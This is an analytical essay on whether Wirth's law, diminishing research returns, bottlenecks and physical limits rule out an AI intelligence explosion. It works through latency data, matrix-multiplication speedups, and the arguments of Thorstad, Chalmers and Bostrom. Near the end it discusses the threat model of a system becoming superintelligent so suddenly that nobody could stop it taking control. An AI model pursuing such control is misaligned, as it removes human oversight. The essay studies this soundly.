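Other versions of the law specify a rate. Under Gates's law, an anonymous joke about Microsoft's Bill Gates, the speed of commercial software halves every 18 months. May's law, named after the computer scientist David May, is that software efficiency halves every 18 months, cancelling out Moore's law. Both are milder than Wirth's version. If hardware doubles in speed while software halves in efficiency, a task takes the same time as before, whereas under Wirth's law it takes longer on each new computer.

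### Keyboard delays from the 1970s to 2017

At least one everyday task, displaying a typed character, has become slower. In *input lag*, the programmer Dan Luu used a high-speed camera to measure how long computers take to show a character after someone presses a key. Machines from the 1970s and 1980s commonly took 30 to 50 milliseconds, while modern ones often took 100 to 200. *Tenfold*, from the research lab Ink & Switch, combines Luu's figures with the lab's own and lists 30 milliseconds for an Apple IIe, 70 for an iMac G4 and 100 for a 2014 MacBook Pro. Luu's own computer had about six times the delay of an Apple II, although its clock speed of 4.2 gigahertz was about 4,000 times as high.

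Some old machines were slower than modern ones. A Symbolics workstation from 1986 took 300 milliseconds, compared with 200 for a Windows PC from 2017, according to figures reproduced by The Mac Observer. Luu tested whatever devices he came across, so his results are a poor guide to the average computer of any period.

Software causes only part of the delay. In *Keyboard latency*, Luu measured 21 keyboards, which took between 15 and 60 milliseconds to register a keypress and pass it to the computer. The median keyboard alone took as long as an Apple II took to show a keypress on the screen. Some of the keyboard's delay is the physical travel of the key, and some comes from keyboards checking their keys too rarely, which saves the manufacturer a little money. By 2022 several manufacturers had started to sell faster keyboards.

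These measurements support Wirth's law for one task, but they have little bearing on the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil. Those forecasts depend on throughput, the amount of work a computer completes per second, and Luu points out that modern computers have much better throughput. The delay between a keypress and the character appearing hardly affects how many matrix multiplications a computer can do in a day.

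### How bloat builds up

Programmers mostly know that their programs could be faster. In the lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) calls performance "the currency of computing", meaning that programmers trade it for properties they value more, such as clear code and the ability to run on different machines. This is often sensible. If a programmer costs $100 an hour and a rented computer costs $1 an hour, an hour of tuning has to save 100 hours of computing to pay for itself. Few programs run often enough for that, but at Google or Amazon, a tiny improvement in a widely used program can save a great deal of money.

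Programmers often save time by reusing a general program for a narrower job. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives the example of a system that has to recognise only the spoken words "yes" and "no". A programmer can build it quickly by adapting a program that recognises a large vocabulary, but the computer then does far more work than the job requires.

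Such losses multiply when programmers build one layer on top of another. If each layer is 80% as efficient as custom code, then after twenty layers the efficiency is

0.8^20 ≈ 0.012,

so the program runs about 87 times as slowly as it could. No single programmer in the chain has given up more than a fifth of the speed.

Developers disagree about how much of this is a mistake. *Some software bloat is OK* (2025) notes that the game Super Mario Bros. took up about 31 kilobytes, less than a single losslessly compressed image in the article. It still defends a significant part of the bloat as a result of using ready-made frameworks, which let developers solve problems that mattered less in the 1990s. ds9a.nl's *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024) is more critical, mainly for security reasons. It argues that software has become so large that developers may not know what code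 they are shipping, and cites a product that ran code hidden in the spreadsheets it was supposed to scan, because of a flaw in a third-party library.

### From six hours to 0.4 seconds

The best-known measurement of bloat is in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, by Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020). They started with a short Python program that multiplies two matrices and improved it step by step on the same computer. Translating it into C, a language closer to the hardware, made it 47 times as fast, and the final version was 62,806 times as fast as the original, according to Mytton's *Paper notes*. Hennessy breaks the total into rounded factors of 50, 7, 20 and 9, which multiply to 63,000.

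A lecture from MIT CSAIL gives running times for another version of the experiment, which divides the optimization into smaller steps and reaches a total speedup of 53,292 times. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, so multiplying two of them takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications.

| Version of the program | Running time in seconds | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
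| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× |
| C with its loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× |
| Compiler set to optimise the code | 54.6 | 3.3× |
| Work spread over all the cores | 3.04 | 18× |
| Matrices divided into small blocks | 1.30 | 2.3× |
| Vector instructions added by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× |

Python is slow because another program, the interpreter, reads the code as it runs and determines what to do at every operation. Java avoids much of this work by translating the code into machine instructions during the run, and C avoids it by translating all the code beforehand. Switching from Python to Java and then to C reduces the running time from almost six hours to 19 minutes.

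The next gain comes from using memory better. A processor fetches neighbouring numbers from memory together. A program that works along a row uses all the numbers in each fetch, while one that works down a column uses only one before it has to fetch again. Changing the order of the three nested loops avoids these extra fetches without changing the arithmetic. Dividing the matrices into small blocks also reduces fetching, because the processor can keep a block in its fast on-chip memory and use each number many times before replacing it.

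The largest single gain, 18-fold, comes from using all 18 of the computer's cores. Vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, give another factor of 3.3. An ordinary serial program can't use either feature. So when designers responded to the end of Dennard scaling by adding cores, they widened the gap between a chip's peak speed and the speed of a typical program. The original Python program ran at 0.00075% of the chip's peak speed, according to Gu's course *Algorithm Engineering*, which reuses the example.

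### Bloat as a reserve of speed

If existing programs waste most of a computer's speed, better programming can recover it without new hardware. A factor of 53,292 is almost 16 doublings, or about 31 years of progress at the two-year pace of Moore's law. The possibility of such gains is a problem for sceptics who cite Wirth's law against an intelligence explosion. AI systems that were good at programming could remove the waste from the world's software, and they would gain more if there was more bloat to remove.

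This reserve is much smaller than the example suggests, because few people who care about speed multiply matrices in plain Python. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) repeated the test on an old two-core computer with matrices of 1,500 rows and columns. Plain Python took 513 seconds, simple C took about 2.2, and NumPy took only 0.17. NumPy is a standard Python library whose core routines specialists have already tuned, so a Python programmer can get a 3,000-fold speedup just by calling it. In the MIT lecture, Intel's library took 0.41 seconds, about as long as the best hand-tuned version.

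AI developers already work this way. They write much of their code in Python but leave the matrix multiplications to highly tuned libraries. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B achieved about 40% of its chips' peak speed, so even perfect software could have made it only 2.5 times as fast on the same arithmetic. The fastest program in the MIT lecture reached a similar 42%. For matrix multiplication, the most important calculation in AI, programmers have already achieved nearly all of the 50,000-fold speedup.

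Other programs have more inefficiency left to remove, but the gains would come irregularly. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that future improvements from software and algorithms will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. Removing bloat also works only once for each program, whereas Moore's law made every program faster every two years.

### The record of better algorithms

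All the versions in the matrix experiment do the same arithmetic. A better algorithm can reach the same answer with fewer operations, so it can still speed up a program that already runs at the chip's peak speed.

The value of a better algorithm usually depends on the size of the problem. If an old method of sorting *n* items takes *n*² steps and a new one takes *n* × log₂ *n*, the new method needs about 100 times fewer steps for 1,000 items, about 50,000 times fewer for a million, and more than 30 million times fewer for a billion.

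*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which Katja Grace wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines past progress in logical satisfiability problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to this progress as better hardware did. Most of the algorithmic improvements were small, and together they formed fairly smooth curves. But people tend to compete to improve performance in the fields where it is well recorded, so these six fields may make algorithmic progress look faster than it usually is.

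Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this bias by starting from textbooks. They collected 113 families of algorithms, each a set of ways to solve one problem, from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to make entirely new uses possible. For problems with a million inputs, 30% of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware, and with a billion inputs, 43% had. They compared formulas for the number of steps instead of timing programs, so their figures can differ from the speedups users got.

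The two studies are compatible because Grace's fields resemble the more successful families in the larger sample, where algorithms have been about as important as chips. Leiserson and colleagues report a similar result for the maximum-flow problem, which involves finding how much can pass through a network of pipes or roads. Since the late 1970s, algorithms had sped up its solution nearly as much as hardware had. For a typical textbook problem, though, almost all of the speedup has come from faster computers.

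### Measuring efficiency in AI

Researchers measure the algorithmic efficiency of AI by how much training compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability. If Wirth's law applied, this amount would rise over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match the loss, or prediction error, of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 has fallen about 700-fold since that year. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.5× a year for seven years.

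The 700-fold figure is reported as a fall in training time, which equals a fall in compute only if the chips are the same and equally busy throughout. Programmers who learned to keep the chips busier would shorten training without reducing the number of operations. The figure may therefore reflect some removal of ordinary bloat as well as better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues also collected other estimates of yearly progress. Some cover only pretraining, the main training run on a large body of text, while others cover everything developers do to improve a model, including later training. The last column shows what each rate would amount to over seven years.

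| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining of small models | 1.5× | 17× |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5× | 610× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3× | 2,200× |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | All methods | 3.5× | 6,400× |
| Ho (2026) | All methods | 10× | 10 million× |

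The estimates differ enormously when compounded over time, partly because the leading developers have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024. But all of them show efficiency rising, the lowest at about the same rate as AI chips' performance per dollar (1.49× a year) and the others much faster.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to identify which inventions had produced the gains. An earlier estimate put the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach's group trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period and found that those inventions accounted for less than a factor of 10. They estimated from the published literature that all the other inventions added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold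 improvement unexplained.

They found the missing gains by comparing models of different sizes. Around 2017, developers began to replace LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, with transformers, which compare all the tokens in a passage directly. A small transformer is only moderately more efficient than a small LSTM, but the advantage grows with training compute, as the advantage of the better sorting method grows with the number of items. When they extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, they could explain a roughly 6,930-fold improvement, most of it from the switch to transformers.

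A developer with a small, fixed amount of computing power would therefore have gained much less from the algorithms of those years than the usual estimates imply. In a software-only intelligence explosion, the stock of chips would also stay fixed. Some of the past gains in algorithmic efficiency appeared only because developers bought far more chips, and those gains would stop growing if training runs stopped getting larger.

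The GPT-2 figure fits this conclusion poorly. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, yet the cost of matching it has fallen about as fast as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the largest models, and much faster than their 1.5× a year for small ones. The periods differ, and better use of the chips may explain part of the gap. Developers may also have found improvements for small models since 2023 that the 2025 study didn't cover. Until someone separates these effects, 1.5× a year seems too low to treat as a firm limit on progress without more compute.

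### The falling cost of a given score

For someone who uses AI, the cost of running a model matters more than the cost of training it. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. This 750-fold fall was considerably faster than the average.

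Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this. If performance per dollar rises 1.49× a year, the rest of the fall is

13 / 1.49 ≈ 8.7-fold a year.

That fall in price reflects several changes besides better algorithms. Developers can train a smaller model for longer, or train it on a larger model's answers, which makes it cheaper to run but not necessarily cheaper to create. Competition can also reduce profit margins. And a cheap model may match an older one's score on a popular test without matching its abilities elsewhere, because developers know which tests their customers look at. Even with these caveats, the cost of a given score has fallen too quickly to support Wirth's law.

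### Waste in AI

AI systems do waste computing power in other ways. Many chips sit idle part of the time. Mytton notes that even very large cloud data centres reach only about 50% utilisation at best, and most computer systems do much worse. Even a busy chip can waste most of its arithmetic capacity waiting for memory, unless the operator serves many users at once.

Long reasoning outputs can also waste computation. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and every token requires another pass through the model. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 50-token answer generates about 100 times as many tokens as one that answers at once. The extra tokens may make the difference between a right and a wrong answer on a hard mathematics problem, but on an easy question they are bloat in Wirth's sense. The falling price per token gives developers less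 reason to remove them.

Using a language model at all can be extremely wasteful. To produce a single token, a model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion operations, roughly as many as the entire matrix multiplication in the MIT lecture. If a user asks it to add two small numbers, it does all this work to find a sum that a processor can compute with one instruction. As in the speech-recognition example, but on a much larger scale, a very general program does a narrow job because nobody wants to write a special one.

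Wirth's law may therefore hold when people move a task from ordinary software to AI, since the task then needs far more computing. Once the task runs on AI, however, the computing it needs tends to fall each year. A model that can program may also reverse the original increase by writing a short conventional program for the task and running that instead.

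## The case from slowing hardware against an intelligence explosion, 2010 to 2025

AI kept improving quickly while Moore's law weakened, because developers spent more and found better algorithms. But an intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, through many rounds, and sceptics cite the chip industry as a case in which every round got harder. The philosopher David Thorstad gives the fullest version of their argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). His best-known figure, an 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, is much too small to stop an explosion by itself, but his points about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer.

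### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In 2010 Chalmers restated Good's argument as a chain of generations, in which each machine designs a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to only about 21%, however many generations follow.

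He defended the thesis briefly, arguing that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. His example was Alan Turing. He thought the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but that it made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that the gap was small, noting that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers. Chalmers had partly anticipated this last objection, since his argument also works for a narrower ability, such as programming, if that ability feeds back into itself and other important abilities rise with it. But the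 objection about timing stands, and Chalmers offered no evidence about later rounds.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that AI research usually meets diminishing returns, with progress easy at first and very difficult later. If each gain in intelligence were half the size of the last, a system could improve itself infinitely many times and never become more than twice as intelligent. Walsh also distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving how one learns it. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people had made all the improvements to the learning algorithms. This was a fair description of systems at the time, though it doesn't show that later systems couldn't do such research. Walsh still expected AI to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but without a runaway increase in intelligence.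 Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, examined each of Walsh's arguments and reached similar conclusions, but thought a singularity more likely than not.

### The research effort behind Moore's law

Economists have measured how quickly returns diminish in several fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple relation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

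"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that a pay rise doesn't count as extra effort. It finds that doubling chip density had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since density kept doubling at about the same pace, each researcher's contribution to the growth rate must have fallen to about an eighteenth of what it had been.

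Thorstad gives the period as 1971 to 2014 and adds examples from other fields. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15%.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and the remaining ones are warier and live in deeper water. AIs doing research might have an advantage because they can master a large body of existing knowledge more easily than a human newcomer can, but the easy discoveries would be gone for them too. Thorstad is very probably right about this, but an intelligence explosion depends on whether the problems get harder faster than the researchers get better.

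### Yudkowsky's series with rising effort

Yudkowsky's series of ever-shorter doublings gives a simple way to test this. At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21.5 doublings between 1971 and 2014. If the effort behind a doubling rose 18-fold over that time, each doubling took

18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

times as much research as the one before. In the series, the AI researchers also think twice as fast after each doubling. They have 1.14 times as much work and do it at twice the speed, so each doubling takes about 57% as long as the last. The total is

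2 / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 4.7 years,

compared with four years if the work never gets harder.

Diminishing returns of the size that Bloom and colleagues measured therefore delay the infinity by about eight months. To cancel out the extra speed, research effort would have had to double each cycle, rising about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 instead of the 18-fold they measured. Thorstad warns that even slowly diminishing returns become severe when they compound over many cycles, but in this model the researchers' speed compounds much faster.

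The series still treats chip research as only thinking. In the last column of the table, building and testing again take six months of every cycle, and faster thinking can't shorten that time.

| Months needed for | Equal effort | Effort rising 1.14× | Rising effort, with six months of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 12 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Third | 6 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
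| Fourth | 3 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Infinitely many | 48 | 56 | no finite total |

As before, the fixed six months keep growth from becoming infinite. The rising effort only makes the doubling time fall more slowly towards six months.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about self-improvement in general in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Many models of self-improvement use differential equations, as Solomonoff did in 1985. Ord argues that the key quantity is the generation time, the physical time one round of feedback takes. Growth can be faster than exponential while generations get shorter, but probably not once they can't get any shorter.

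The result also depends on how long the first doubling takes. The data behind the 18-fold figure end in 2014, and at TSMC's recent rate, the density of a typical mix of circuits takes about ten years to double. If at least as many researchers now need ten years for a doubling that once took two, the effort per doubling has risen at least fivefold. If this was a single jump and effort rises 1.14-fold per doubling from now on, the series begins with a ten-year doubling and adds up to about 23 years, not counting building time. If every further doubling instead brought another fivefold jump, each would take longer than the last and there would be no explosion in chips. A few years of slow growth are not enough to show which case is closer to the truth.

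Denser chips now mostly allow more AI researchers to run at once rather than making each one faster, and copies of one model might work together badly because they would share the same blind spots. However, progress can still speed up if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their combined output. If each doubling of chip density takes 1.14 times as much work as the last, doubling the number of researchers only has to raise their combined output by more than 14% for the next doubling of density to come sooner.

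### Thorstad's target

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, which is a stronger claim than that AI will progress rapidly. He defines it as the claim that the general intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate, through self-improvement, until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude and causes a fundamental break in history. Most advocates consider exponential growth too slow, because even a quantity that doubles every two years takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold. They usually assume hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at a definite date.

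Thorstad thinks such a claim needs unusually strong evidence, since very fast growth tends to level off. For much of the twentieth century, world population grew exponentially or even hyperbolically, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and a United Nations projection he cites has it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

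A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, disputes how extraordinary the claim is. The commenter cites work by David Roodman that found a hyperbolic pattern in the long history of economic growth, and sees nothing extraordinary in that pattern continuing. If it did, a large rise in machine intelligence would be unsurprising. The population example weakens this reply, because population growth probably drove much of the historical acceleration, and population no longer grows hyperbolically. AIs doing research might restore the pattern by taking the place of the missing people, but the two sides disagree about whether they can.

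### Bottlenecks

Thorstad takes his argument about bottlenecks from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, applied to research instead of a computer program. In hardware, the slow steps include mining materials, building factories and equipment, and generating electricity. Thorstad accepts that AI could speed these up, but not that it could make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight.

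The forum essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* adds experiments as another limit on AI progress. An AI system might produce good hypotheses very quickly, but someone still has to test them on real materials, robots or people. Running many experiments at once helps, but it doesn't make each one faster. AI research also needs experiments, although most of them run on computers.

Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. A bottleneck would prevent growth to infinity, as the last column of the table shows, but in his own example the process still becomes up to ten times as fast, so it could complete a decade of progress in a year. To rule out a large acceleration, he would need to show that the slow steps make up a large share of the work and that AI systems can't get around them. A software-only intelligence explosion would avoid the factory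 bottleneck, and economists' models of AI research differ on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow it.

### Physical limits

Thorstad also cites the obstacles that chip makers have met, such as heat, the cost of factories, and transistors only about ten atoms wide. He argues that any other way of improving AI will eventually run into limits of its own.

His figure for transistor width supports a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's series than diminishing returns do. If manufacturers could shrink a transistor from ten atoms across to one, in both directions, they could fit 100 times as many on a chip. That is fewer than seven doublings, which would take about four and a half years in the series with rising effort. The estimate is crude, because only the smallest parts of a transistor are that narrow and manufacturers can also stack transistors in layers. Even so,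 shrinking alone can't support an argument that requires dozens of further doublings.

This premise is weaker when applied to AI as a whole. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* claims that nothing grows exponentially forever and that AI will level off within about a factor of ten of human knowledge. A commenter agrees that AI will level off, but expects this to happen far above human ability. People learn from much less data than language models do, which shows that better learning methods are possible, and the human brain has constraints that a computer lacks, such as having to fit through the birth canal. The fact that growth must end somewhere therefore offers little reassurance about superhuman AI, unless there is a reason to think it will end early.

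Moore's law is also a poor example of how such a limit affects AI. Training compute kept growing quickly after gains in transistor density slowed, because developers bought more chips, although higher spending has limits too.

### Effort per doubling and effort per unit

Thorstad uses the 18-fold figure again in his criticism of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom proposed that

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

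Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capability every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thought was broadly in line with Moore's law and progress in software. A system with twice the capability would then gain twice as many units a year from the same effort, so recalcitrance would fall as capability rose. Once AI systems did the design work themselves, optimisation power would rise as well, and under Bostrom's assumptions intelligence would approach infinity after 18 months.

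Thorstad is right that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, but he confuses effort per doubling with effort per unit when he concludes that recalcitrance in hardware has been rising. From 1971 to 2014, the effort per doubling rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors each doubling added per square millimetre rose about three-million-fold. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000. Replacing constant effort with the measured rise in Bostrom's equation makes recalcitrance inversely proportional to capability to the power 0.81 instead of 1. Capability then grows somewhat more slowly, but it still becomes infinite in a finite time.

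With this correction, the equation holds only if capability means hardware. Thorstad's other, more important objection to Bostrom is that intelligence doesn't rise in step with hardware.

### Transistors and intelligence

By Thorstad's count, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, or 25 doublings. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in those 50 years. Thorstad finds this implausible. He asks anyone who accepts it to explain what they mean by "intelligence", and why machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people in that sense should be expected to have godlike powers.

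Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows sublinearly with hardware, so doubling the hardware less than doubles the intelligence. His main evidence is a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, he says, computing power had grown exponentially but performance had improved at best linearly.

For chess and Go, the straight line is partly a result of the logarithmic scale. Both use Elo ratings, in which the stronger player's expected odds depend on the lead in points, *D*:

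odds = 10^(D/400).

Every additional 400 points therefore multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of computing power adds 60 points. Twenty-five doublings then add 1,500 points at a steady rate, while the odds of beating an opponent who was originally an equal match rise from even to about 5,600 to 1. The odds here grow roughly with the square root of computing power.

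Thorstad says that intelligence must grow sublinearly with computing power, and that it can therefore grow exponentially only if computing power grows faster than exponentially. The second claim is true if intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power, but not if it grows with the square root, which is also sublinear, or any other fixed power. If computing power doubles every two years, its square root doubles every four, which is slower but still exponential.

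Odds are not obviously a better measure of intelligence than ratings, though. Walsh pointed out that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, and Chalmers admitted that an argument for an explosion on one scale will fail on a suitably rescaled one. So neither a straight line in Elo ratings nor the exponential curve it becomes when converted to odds is good evidence of whether returns to intelligence are weak or strong. Weather forecasting is a harder case for believers in an explosion, because it suggests that some problems give poor returns to anyone, however intelligent. Small errors in the starting data grow rapidly, so each extra day of useful forecast requires a large improvement in precision.

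Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and said in 2024 that no plausible one had appeared. METR's time horizon, which grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, is now a reasonable candidate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it rises less than proportionally with training compute, so it is another sublinear measure that grew exponentially because computing power did. However, it covers only software tasks, not general intelligence.

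### More researchers or better ones

The feedback loop may work even if better hardware doesn't make AI systems more intelligent, because a developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. The commenter on *Summary* thinks the best arguments for an explosion are economic ones like this. If investment makes a year of AI research cheap enough, quickly enough, total research output can grow faster than the problems get harder. Progress then accelerates even though each doubling of intelligence takes more work than the last.

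The commenter concedes that this doesn't show any machine will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. But if AI systems did orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people, the practical effects would still be very large.

This reply avoids the problem with the 33 million figure because it counts research output instead of intelligence. For sceptics, it also makes measuring chess ratings and transistor counts less important than measuring how much progress extra AI researchers add and how quickly those returns diminish in AI research itself.

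### The weak singularity hypothesis

Two recent papers defend a more modest claim. *Rebooting the singularity*, co-written by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments behind it, and is less vulnerable to the usual objections. It also defends the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when the growth it describes would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more to the sceptics. Its abstract calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

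In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an October 2025 podcast interview with Jacob Haimes, Thorstad rejected the move to a weak version. He described it as the claim that AI will keep growing until it reaches general intelligence, without necessarily accelerating or surpassing people by orders of magnitude. He said people are free to defend that, but it is "an entirely different claim" and needs a separate discussion. He accused some of them of adding "weak" to back away from what advocates had said before. He acknowledged that others had built mathematical models against his position, but said he more often met other kinds of reply.

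Thorstad has a point about the history, since Good wrote of leaving human intelligence far behind, and Solomonoff's and Bostrom's equations lead to infinity. But the change of definition matters for his practical conclusion. He wanted to weaken the argument, associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that a system could become superintelligent so suddenly that nobody could stop it from taking control. Slower growth, he argues, leaves more time for people to respond and for competing systems to emerge. The time left depends on the actual speed, though, and growth that is too slow to meet his definition of a singularity can still be too fast for governments or companies to manage.

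The premises about bottlenecks and physical limits make infinite growth very unlikely, but they don't rule out this slower kind of growth. Even if shrinking stopped for good after a hundredfold gain in density, chips in the series with rising effort and six months of building would reach that limit in less than seven years, compared with about 13 at the old pace of Moore's law. Ideas getting harder to find at the rate that Bloom and colleagues measured up to 2014 would not prevent this either. The toy series doesn't show that such an acceleration is likely, since it assumes that AI researchers can already replace the whole human workforce in chip research. Ruling it out would require evidence that building takes much longer, that returns diminish much more steeply, or that AI systems can't do the work.

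## Models of AI research with limited computing power, 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend much less on better chips than Moravec's or Kurzweil's did. MacAskill and Moorhouse divide current progress in AI into three parts. Each year, training compute for leading models grows about 4.5-fold, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold, and improvements made after the main training run add roughly another factor of three, according to an informal estimate from Anthropic. Multiplied together, these come to about 40-fold a year, or 5.3 doublings. The performance per dollar of AI chips rises 49% a year, which accounts for only 0.6 of those doublings.

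Many advocates now argue for a software-only intelligence explosion. The usual objection is that researchers need computing power to test algorithms, so a fixed stock of chips would hold back even a huge number of AI researchers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) write that experts "disagree wildly" about this. The economic models of 2025 and 2026 haven't settled the question, partly because several of their estimates fall very close to the line between progress that speeds up by itself and progress that fades.

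### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more chip factories, whose chips run more AI systems and robots.

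The software loop doesn't require building anything physical, so its main delays are experiments, many of which take hours or days, and large training runs, which take months. New chip designs must be tested and manufactured before use, and Nvidia has taken about two years for each recent generation. A new chip factory takes four to five years to build, although robots might shorten that.

Slow growth in transistor density and the rising cost of transistors weaken the chip technology loop that Yudkowsky and Solomonoff described, but they don't affect the software loop as long as existing chips are enough.

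Cunningham and colleagues point out a further loop, in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips for training and experiments. This already happens inside individual companies. The researchers leave it out of their main estimate because it is slower, which seems reasonable given how long power stations and factories take to build.

### Amdahl's law for research

Suppose a research project takes ten months, with nine spent on thinking, programming and writing and one spent waiting for experiments. If AI speeds up the nine months tenfold and leaves the experiments alone, the project takes 1.9 months. In Amdahl's formula, the speedup is

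1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3.

Even if thinking were infinitely fast, the month of waiting would remain, so the project could speed up at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's example. After the tenfold speedup in thinking, waiting takes up more than half of the project, so further speedups in thinking help much less. If waiting had taken half of the original ten months, the project could speed up at most twofold.

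These ceilings hold only if experiments stay as slow as before. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that experiments can get faster, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If a better algorithm trains the same model with a third of the compute, the month of waiting becomes ten days and the ceiling rises to 30. If the loop keeps improving both parts of the work, there is no fixed ceiling.

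Researchers may not use gains in training efficiency to shorten experiments. When training became more efficient in the past, developers trained more capable models instead of finishing early. If researchers have to test an idea on a model close to the size of the largest ones, experiments can take as long as ever even as algorithms improve.

A slow share can also appear within the algorithms themselves. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose computing costs add up, where AI systems can improve only one of them. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency *A* follows

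1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂,

which is Amdahl's law again. Progress comes as a spurt that ends once the neglected process accounts for most of the cost. Some improvements also have low ceilings of their own. Code that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

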